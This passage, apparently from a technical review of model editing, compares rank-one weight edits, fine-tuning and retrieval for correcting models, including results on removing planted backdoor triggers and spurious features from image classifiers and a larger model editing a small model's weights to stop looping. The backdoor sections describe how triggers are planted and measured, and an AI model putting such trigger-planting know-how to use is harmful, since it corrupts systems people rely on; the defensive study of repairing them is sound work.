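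Their preferred method fine-tunes one layer of CLIP, then blends the new weights with the original ones. They compared it with doing the same to the whole model on three tasks: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers and estimating distances from a car. On both digit tasks, changing the whole model gave a better balance between accuracy on the new task and accuracy on undamaged ImageNet pictures. For distances, changing a single later layer could do better. On degraded pictures, changing one layer retained more accuracy than changing the whole model for some layers in each task, but less for others, so restricting an edit to one layer doesn't guarantee robustness.

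### Steering a corrupted picture to the clean answer

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification*, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one that traced ROME's collapse, used rank-one edits for faults that come from corrupted training data. Each edit needs a corrupted picture $\tilde x$ and a cleansed version $x$ of the same picture. Let their keys at the edited layer be $\tilde k$ and $k$. The new value for the corrupted key is the output that the layer already gives for the cleansed picture, $v_* = Wk$. The gap in ROME's formula is then

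$$v_* - W\tilde k = W(k - \tilde k),$$

which is the effect of the corruption on the layer's output, with the sign reversed.

Repairing a fault should do less harm than adding a fact, because the later layers already turn $Wk$ into the right answer. The edit also moves outputs only far enough to undo the corruption, and by the formula for side effects, a smaller gap between the current and target outputs means smaller shifts for every other input.

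Yang and colleagues argue more formally that an edit disturbs existing associations when its key has a component outside the span of the keys used to compute $C$, because the formula can't separate that component from those associations. This may happen when a maintainer adapts a classifier to an unfamiliar kind of picture. A classifier with a hidden trigger has seen corrupted pictures in training, so their keys lie inside the span. Yang and colleagues also argue that estimating the key well for an unfamiliar kind of picture takes many samples. Bringing the typical error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least $\delta/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\delta$ measures how much the pictures vary, so halving the error takes four times as many. A network that has already learned from both versions of a picture may need only one pair.

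The argument about the span fits poorly with the evidence from AlphaEdit. An edit can act on a component outside the span without changing the output for any recorded key. If a corrupted key were instead a mixture of clean keys, editing its output would change at least one clean output. The case for repair therefore rests more on the value, which the network can already use, than on the position of the key.

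The formula also suggests that a repair puts at risk clean pictures of the class that the trigger produces. In one of the paper's examples, a trigger makes the classifier label a lizard as a tench, a fish. The repair moves outputs away from whatever the trigger adds, so pictures of real tench could lose some of the signal that identifies them. Such a loss would barely change overall accuracy across 1,000 classes.

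### Choosing the layer

Earlier work usually edited a classifier's last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues found that the best layer varies, and they choose it by a calculation similar to the one that Dai and colleagues used to score neurons. Let $h_i$ be feature $i$ at some layer, and let $f$ be the network's output. They change the corrupted picture into the cleansed one in small steps, $\hat x_\alpha = \tilde x + \alpha(x - \tilde x)$, and credit each feature with

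$$M_i = \big(h_i(x) - h_i(\tilde x)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat x_\alpha)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha.$$

If the features change at a constant rate along the way, these credits add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ at every layer, which makes the layers comparable. The score for a layer is the size of the matrix $M(C^{-1}\tilde k)^T$, and the method edits the layer with the highest score. When $M$ is a single column, the score is simply

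$$\|M\|\,\|C^{-1}\tilde k\|.$$

For example, credits of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2)$ both add up to 1, but their lengths are about 0.7 and 3.6. If the two layers have the same second factor, the method picks the one with credits of $(3, -2)$, even though they partly cancel. Yang and colleagues present the score as a proxy for how much editing a layer would reduce the fault.

In the "dynamic" version of the method, the algorithm edits the chosen layer, tests the model, then chooses a layer again. It stops when the corrupted and cleansed pictures give nearly the same output, or when the loss of accuracy reaches a preset budget. Like the 0.25% limit, this budget is part of the reason the loss on clean pictures is small. Measuring that loss also takes labelled pictures, so a repair from "one cleansed sample" needs more data than that sample.

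### Removing hidden triggers

Yang and colleagues first planted triggers in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives overall accuracy and the trigger's success rate as percentages, with the number of cleansed images in brackets. Patching prunes neurons, while P-ClArC and A-ClArC add modules that compensate for the corruption. The static version of the editing method always changes the last layer.

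| | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, trigger | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning (1) | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Patching (20) | 89.70 | 12.19 | 65.59 | 13.81 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 89.97 | 6.21 | 65.42 | 8.09 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.53 | 6.32 | 67.17 | 8.73 |
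| Static editing (1) | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Dynamic editing (1) | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Dynamic editing (20) | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

With twenty pictures, dynamic editing almost eliminated the trigger's effect and lost only 0.06 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on ImageNet. No other method in the table did as well on either measure with the same number of pictures.

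The one-sample results are more mixed. On CIFAR-10, editing with a single pair cut the trigger's success rate to 1.34% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On ImageNet, it removed the trigger nearly as well, but accuracy fell by 2.28 points. Static editing reduced accuracy by about half as much. Fine-tuning on twenty pictures reduced it by only 0.63 points, but the trigger still worked on more than a fifth of the pictures.

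The repairs also worked on triggers that looked different from the one in the example. In one test, the classifier had learned a trigger at four levels of visibility. An edit based on one level cut the trigger's success rate at all four from over 95% to between 5% and 8%, while accuracy fell from 92.85% to 91.21%. In another test, the trigger could appear in different parts of the picture. An edit based on one position cut its success rate at the other positions to between 9% and 10%, while accuracy fell by 0.38 percentage points.

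### When a classifier relies on the wrong feature

A classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues added a meaningless pattern to many training pictures of one class, so the classifier learned to use the pattern as a clue. They compared accuracy on pictures of that class with and without the pattern. A good repair should make the two scores equal without lowering accuracy on the clean pictures.

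| | CIFAR-10, overall | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, with pattern | ImageNet, overall | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94.00 | 94.42 | 100.00 | 69.04 | 81.25 | 91.66 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 93.47 | 88.97 | 99.62 | 68.18 | 64.58 | 74.99 |
| P-ClArC (20) | 88.29 | 16.89 | 17.12 | 66.84 | 8.32 | 10.91 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 92.41 | 76.77 | 79.34 | 67.01 | 75.66 | 82.25 |
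| Dynamic editing (1) | 92.93 | 94.29 | 96.15 | 67.50 | 81.66 | 85.83 |
| Dynamic editing (20) | 93.99 | 94.30 | 94.42 | 68.94 | 81.25 | 83.33 |

Dynamic editing with twenty pictures nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-10 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On ImageNet, it reduced the gap from about 10 points to 2.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of clean performance because one class in a thousand has almost no weight in the average. On ImageNet, P-ClArC lowered overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, but accuracy on clean pictures of the affected class fell from 81% to 8%. Fine-tuning had the same problem on a smaller scale, losing 0.9 points overall and 17 points on those pictures.

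Yang and colleagues also tested a fault that nobody had planted. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, some pictures of benign lesions contain coloured patches, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The researchers made cleansed versions by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

| | Overall (%) | Clean (%) | With patches (%) |
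|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning (10) | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning (20) | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| A-ClArC (20) | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Static editing (10) | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| Dynamic editing (10) | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

Dynamic editing cut the gap from 26 points to 1.5 and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by half a point. Fine-tuning on ten pictures preserved clean accuracy but hardly reduced the gap. Fine-tuning on twenty reduced the gap but lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points. The edit removed a false clue, and accuracy on pictures with patches fell to roughly the level of the others. It didn't improve how well the classifier judges lesions, so a hospital would still need a better classifier.

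The third fault was that the model tended to use an empty part of the image as evidence when reading handwritten digits. Editing the model with one cleansed image reduced its measured reliance on the empty area by about a third, while accuracy fell from 99.17% to 99.03%.

### A language model stuck in a loop

Some faults stop a language model from using abilities it already has. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, writes out its reasoning before it answers and often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, improve Qwen's mathematics without gradient training, an approach they call weight-space programming. Astra could run code on the weights and test Qwen on a limited number of practice problems. Its best edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016%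 of the total.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |

The edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical knowledge. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Before the edit, the model finished so few answers that its score could hardly have been higher. Afterwards, roughly seven in ten of the answers it finished were right. Takehi and colleagues also tried the approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

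To find the fault, Astra wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction $d$ in the model's hidden state that goes with looping. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, shows the edit itself, which subtracts this direction from the output weights of 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19. If the edit subtracts $c_i d$ from the column of neuron $i$, then the layer's output for a key $q$ changes by

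$$-\Big(\sum_i c_i q_i\Big)\,d.$$

This is again a rank-one update. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes it as a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's hidden state along a chosen direction. The strength of the push depends on how active the selected neurons are. The formula has no key covariance to protect ordinary text, so any protection must come from choosing neurons that are active mainly during loops.

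The three scores are weak evidence about side effects. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the practice problems came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, so IFEval is the only test of a skill that Astra wasn't trying to improve. The large gain on IFEval is encouraging, but the unedited model probably lost many points to looping there too, and recovering them could outweigh considerable damage elsewhere. The scores don't cover factual recall, translation or computer code, and they don't show whether the model still solves the problems it solved before. Text that should repeat, such as a table or a song with a chorus, would be a particularly useful test.

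The result also varied with the number of practice attempts. Astra's best edit came from a run with 50 attempts. A run with 25 scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% IFEval score from a run with 10. Maier notes that each number was tried in only one run, so nobody knows how much of this variation is chance. He also points out the lack of a comparison with simpler ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) mentions an audit in which changing settings also recovered much of the performance.

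Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared Astra's edit with gradient training. Syed fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, which took two to nine minutes. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed's reproduction of Astra's edit scored 52.1% on MATH-500, and the gradient edits scored about 46%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and a gradient edit scored 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit gave 62.2% at the longer limit and used half as many tokens.

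Syed's analysis also shows why the number of changed weights is a poor guide to side effects. The gradient edits mostly changed the weights of features that have nearly the same value for every input, which has almost the same effect as adding a constant vector to the hidden state. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked equally well. Changing even very few of these weights can therefore shift the hidden state for every clean input.

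It is not yet clear how widely this approach works. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several leading models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights, and concluded that they cannot yet reliably patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results on a model with seven billion weights. The six edits that the editing models completed averaged 89.7% on the target tasks, compared with 73.0% for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices. The weight changes were larger than in smaller models, and only the large changes damaged the model.

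## When does editing do better than fine-tuning or retrieval?

Editing has fewer clear advantages over fine-tuning and retrieval than early comparisons suggested. It suits a maintainer who wants to correct a few facts in a model that answers many queries, because each edit takes seconds or minutes and adds no time to each answer. For thousands of facts, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked better in recent work. Retrieval, which puts stored text in the prompt, gave the most accurate answers in the broadest comparison but doubled the time per query.

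### Why fine-tuning looked so weak

Editing studies usually include fine-tuning as a baseline, and it usually does badly. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this failure to the order of training. Editing researchers typically train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next without returning, whereas ordinary training goes through the whole set several times.

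A toy model with three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, shows how training on one fact can change the outputs for others. Its outputs for three facts are $a+b$, $b+c$ and $a+c$, and each should be 1. All the weights start at zero. Training on fact 1 raises $a$ and $b$ to 0.5 each, which also raises the outputs for the other two facts from 0 to 0.5.

| After training on | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
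| Fact 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fact 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Fact 3 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| All three again | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| All three a third time | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

After one pass, the newest fact is exactly right and the oldest is furthest off. Further passes bring all three close to 1, because the weights $a = b = c = 0.5$ satisfy all of them at once.

The same thing happened in Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues split 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained the model on them with FT-M, which updates an MLP layer using every token of the answer. After a single pass, success was 96% on the last group but only 51% on the first. After five passes through the whole set, it was at least 97% on every group.

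The experiments also included AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Like SoLA, it trains adapters, each a pair of thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 has about 59 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only about 147,000. The table gives percentages for ZsRE. "General" is average accuracy on five tasks, including arithmetic, translation and Natural Questions.

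| | Reliability, one fact at a time | Reliability, repeated rounds | General, one fact at a time | General, repeated rounds | General, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 28.3 | 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 44.8 | 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B, FT-M | 41.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5 | 88.5 | 25.4 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
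| Qwen2.5 7B, FT-M | 58.7 | 99.8 | 25.4 | 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdaLoRA | 3.4 | 90.6 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 58.5 |

Repeated rounds fixed reliability but left a large loss of general abilities, especially with FT-M. Much of this loss came from updating the weights after every fact, which makes the steps erratic. Averaging the gradient over a batch of facts greatly reduced the loss but slightly reduced generalization. The old baselines had another flaw besides training order. FT-L trains only on the last token of the answer, and its reliability stayed near zero in both conditions.

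### The corrected scores, up to 100,000 facts

Yang and colleagues then looked for the best part of the network to train. In Llama 3 8B they tried five components in each of 32 layers. Nearly all of the 160 gave near-perfect reliability, but they differed more in generalization and general abilities. Training several layers, or the whole model, worked poorly and disrupted general abilities. Their method, LocFT-BF, therefore trains only a small part of the network, such as $W_{proj}$ in layer 22 of Llama 3, in repeated rounds and in batches. The table gives percentages after editing 3,000 ZsRE facts, with freely generated answers.

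| | Llama 3 8B, reliability | Llama 3 8B, generalization | Llama 3 8B, general | Mistral 7B, reliability | Mistral 7B, generalization | Mistral 7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 44.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 24.3 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 40.4 | 23.4 | 44.2 |
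| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 42.7 |

LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per fact on Llama 3, while AlphaEdit took 12. Across three models and three datasets, its reliability averaged 34 points above the next best method. It generalized poorly on CounterFact, scoring 11.8% on Qwen2.5 7B compared with 40.9% for MEMIT. MEMIT's procedure already puts random text in front of the prompt, as CounterFact's test prompts do. Yang and colleagues report that adding such text to LocFT-BF's training data removed this disadvantage.

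The largest test edited 100,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B. Reliability was 99.8%, generalization was 57.6%, and the score for general abilities fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. In two smaller models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit, general abilities fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

Part of this advantage comes from processing all the facts together, as MEMIT does with its batches. If new facts arrive later, LocFT-BF has to train again on the accumulated set or wait until there are enough for a batch. Retraining is practical for a few thousand facts, since 3,000 take about 14 minutes. Yang and colleagues also chose the layers using three of the five general tasks they later reported, which may slightly inflate the method's results.

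More seriously, the comparison doesn't measure locality. The general score would reveal a broad loss of factual recall, but it could miss errors about neighbouring subjects, which were fine-tuning's worst fault in the 2022 tests. Training in rounds and batches might reduce these errors, but good scores on arithmetic and translation can't establish that it does.

### Facts written as free text

In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) re-examined fine-tuning on longer texts and measured locality. They varied four settings: the training target (the last token or the whole answer), the layers trained (one or all), the weights trained (MLP or attention), and whether they used the model's usual chat format. They call the best combination FT-UKE.

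Earlier studies of free-text editing used MMLU questions to check for side effects, and no method's score changed by more than about 1.2%. Xiong and colleagues replaced the MMLU questions with related Wikipedia passages, random Wikipedia passages and unrelated short facts. The table shows the percentage of word overlap between the model's answer and the reference for Llama 3 8B after single edits. For unrelated prompts, the reference is the unedited model's answer. UnKE and AnyEdit are editing methods designed for long texts.

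| | UnKEBench, edited question | UnKEBench, paraphrase | UnKEBench, unrelated | AKEW, edited question | AKEW, paraphrase | AKEW, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 55.7 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats the specialised methods, and it clearly does on paraphrases. But their overall score is a plain average of the three columns, so on UnKEBench a gain of 19 points on paraphrases outweighs a loss of 10 points on unrelated prompts. A maintainer who cares most about clean inputs would prefer AnyEdit on UnKEBench and FT-UKE on AKEW. With every method, a single edit changed much of the wording of answers to unrelated prompts, though similarity was much higher when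 measured by meaning (81% for FT-UKE on UnKEBench).

### When there is little training data

The main evidence against fine-tuning comes from *KnowledgeSmith* by Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They arranged facts in hierarchies, from broad concepts to specific cases, and tested updates with multiple-choice questions. On Llama 3 8B, they compared AlphaEdit with LoRA and with ReLearn, a method designed to make models forget.

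Luo and colleagues conclude that editing balances new and old knowledge better than LoRA when data are scarce. With ten training examples, accuracy on the updated subject was 25% for the editing method AlphaEdit and 16.7% for both LoRA and ReLearn. LoRA was unstable as the data grew, and its accuracy fell as low as 12.5% with 1,000 examples. Its accuracy on other subjects fell from 63.0% with one example to 61.6% with 1,000.

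The difference is real in their data, but it's a weak reason to choose editing. The questions have four options, so AlphaEdit's 25% is what random guessing would score. A model that still gives its old answers can score below that, so 25% may be an improvement, but the edited model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong. The LoRA result also conflicts with the near-perfect scores that Yang and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning one layer. The two groups used different facts, tests and training settings, so LoRA's instability here doesn't extend to fine-tuning in general.

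Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify failures in open-ended answers. The table gives percentages.

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The update spreads to related facts it should leave alone | 35 | 15 |
| The model contradicts itself about related facts | 30 | 12 |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22 | 18 |
| The old fact remains | 20 | 35 |
| Performance on unrelated tasks drops | 18 | 10 |
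| The model invents more false statements | 5 | 4 |

Editing was better at replacing the old fact but did more collateral damage. This part of the study did not include LoRA, so these rates don't show whether editing fails more or less often than fine-tuning.

### Looking the fact up instead

SCR (selective contextual reasoning), the method proposed in *Knowledge Updating?*, stores each new fact as text instead of changing the model's weights. For each question, a retriever finds the best-matching texts, usually the top three in these tests, and a filter removes irrelevant ones. The model then reads the remaining texts along with the question. If no stored text is relevant, the model answers from its own weights.

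Ren and colleagues compared SCR with the weight-editing methods on the same long sequences of facts. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B after the full sequences and includes the codebook method GRACE for comparison. Locality is again the percentage of correct answers, so the target is the unedited model's score.

| | ZsRE, reliability | ZsRE, generalization | ZsRE, locality | ZsRE, portability | Wikidata, reliability | Wikidata, locality | Wikidata, portability |
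|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 3.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 30.5 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 40.9 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 88.2 | 28.4 | 32.9 |

SCR's advantage is largest on portability. A model that has the new fact in its prompt can reason from it as it would from any other text, whereas an edited model often only repeats the new answer. On news events, SCR's portability was 53%, against 14% for AlphaEdit. That comparison favours SCR somewhat, because SCR received the original event descriptions and the weight editors received facts extracted from those descriptions.

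AlphaEdit took 14 seconds to write each fact, and the edited model then answered a query in 0.83 seconds. SCR stored facts almost instantly but took 1.67 seconds per query with 100 stored facts and 1.75 with 1,000. Editing 1,000 facts with AlphaEdit takes nearly four hours, and the extra time SCR takes per query adds up to the same amount after about 15,000 queries. A busy service would reach that point quickly, but an internal tool whose facts change every week might never reach it.

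Graphics memory use was about 31.1 gigabytes with either 100 or 1,000 facts in the store, and retrieving ten texts instead of one added only about 50 megabytes. These measurements all include SCR, so they don't show how much more memory it uses than the model alone.

### Does retrieval really win?

SCR has high locality partly by design, since an unrelated question that retrieves nothing goes to the unchanged model. But retrieval doesn't guarantee the same answers on clean inputs, because the filter makes mistakes and irrelevant text in the prompt can change the answer. On the Wikidata facts, SCR lowered locality from 29.7% to 11.6% on Llama 2 7B and from 31.9% to 22.2% on Mistral 7B. In a stricter test that required identical wording, SCR kept 65% of unrelated answers with one stored fact and 46% after the full sequence.

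SCR also depends on finding the right text. On ZsRE, its reliability was 97% with ten stored facts, 95% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. With 1,000 facts, reliability was 76% when SCR retrieved only the best match and 91% when it retrieved five. The store never held more than about 1,300 facts in these tests, so they are weak evidence of how SCR would perform with 100,000, where many texts would look alike.

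The fine-tuning baselines were also weak. Ren and colleagues included FT-L and AdaLoRA but trained them on one fact after another, and both scored close to zero on Llama 3.1 after the full ZsRE sequence. AdaLoRA rose from about 4% to 90% when Yang and colleagues trained it in repeated rounds. SCR has therefore beaten sequential editing and poorly trained fine-tuning baselines, but these results don't show that it would beat well-trained fine-tuning on reliability. Its lead on portability may be more secure, because LocFT-BF's results don't include a portability test.

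Combining editing with retrieval didn't help. SCR reached 27% portability on Llama 3.1 after AlphaEdit had written the ZsRE facts into the model, compared with 46% on the unedited model. The edits apparently made the model worse at using the text it was given. After 100 ROME edits, the model was so damaged that supplying the right text made no difference.

### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

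Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it, for example to adapt it to a customer's task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to earlier edits in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The later training used commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edited facts.

On ZsRE, edited models lost an average of 38.10% of their reliability under full fine-tuning and 28.71% under LoRA. These losses are relative, so full fine-tuning would reduce a reliability of 90% to about 56%. Judging by the underlying scores, the LoRA column appears to be swapped with the column for DoRA, a similar method. LoRA's average loss would then be 29.88%, which is too small a difference to matter.

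Results varied widely around these averages. Full fine-tuning reduced reliability by 4.5% on GPT-J, 35% on GPT-2 XL and 74% on Llama 2 7B. The loss also depended on the editing method. After 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning left MEMIT's reliability at about 80% but cut AlphaEdit's from 97% to 18%. Maintainers have no simple rule for predicting whether an edit will last.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they occupy directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so later training can overwrite them without penalty. This explanation seems incomplete for plain gradient descent, which should hardly change the weights along directions that the training text's keys hardly use. LoRA can reach such directions more easily because one of its thin matrices normally starts with random values. Training other layers could also change a subject's key before it reaches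 the edited matrix, or change how the model uses that matrix's output.

An experiment on Llama 2 supports the last possibility. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, fine-tuning only the unedited layers cut reliability from 100% to 60%, nearly as much as fine-tuning only the edited layers (58%). The score for neighbouring subjects rose, so the facts from the original training did not fade in the same way. Cheng and colleagues recommend both kinds of partial fine-tuning for removing unwanted edits, because reliability was still 91% after they fine-tuned all the layers. However, in their main results for the same model, method and dataset, reliability fell to between 49% and 57% after they fine-tuned all the layers, so the advantage of partial fine-tuning is doubtful.

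A model that loses an edit doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Averages can also hide how many edits stop or start working. In one test of 10,000 edits to GPT-J, reliability fell by only 3 points, but 18% of the edits that had worked no longer did, and others had started to work.

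Editing also made later fine-tuning less effective, lowering performance on the new task by about 6% on average with LoRA and 15% with full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning is planned, it is therefore better to do it before editing, or to keep the new facts as text, which later training can't erase. Developers also can't assume that routine fine-tuning will preserve a protective edit or remove a malicious one.

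### The missing comparison with retraining

None of these comparisons includes a model retrained from scratch, although avoiding retraining is the main reason to edit. Retraining a large model for an experiment would be very expensive, but a model the size of GPT-2 would be enough for a first test. Researchers could train one model without a set of new facts and another with them, then compare the second with edited, fine-tuned and retrieval-based versions of the first.

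Such a test would also give locality scores a baseline by measuring how many unrelated answers change under retraining. Two models trained on the same data can answer unrelated questions differently because they started from different random weights. If retraining changes 10% of unrelated answers, an edit that changes 5% looks good. Without that baseline, researchers can only compare an edit with the ideal of no change.

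Two smaller gaps would be cheaper to fill. Corrected fine-tuning needs a test on neighbouring subjects, and it needs the retention test that Cheng and colleagues applied to edits. Until then, the evidence supports different options for different uses:

| Use | Best-supported option | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A few urgent corrections in a heavily used model | Weight editing | The new fact can leak into related answers, and may not support further reasoning |
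| Thousands of short facts, collected in batches | Fine-tuning one layer in repeated rounds | Effects on neighbouring subjects are unknown |
| Long passages that users will ask about in many ways | Fine-tuning, or retrieval if queries are few | Fine-tuning can change unrelated answers more than specialised editing does |
| Facts that change often, or that users will reason from | Retrieval | Slower answers, and errors when the search finds the wrong text |
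| A model that developers will soon fine-tune again | Retrieval, or editing after the fine-tuning | Nobody can yet predict which edits will last |
| Broad changes to what a model knows or does | Retraining | No direct comparison measures its advantage |
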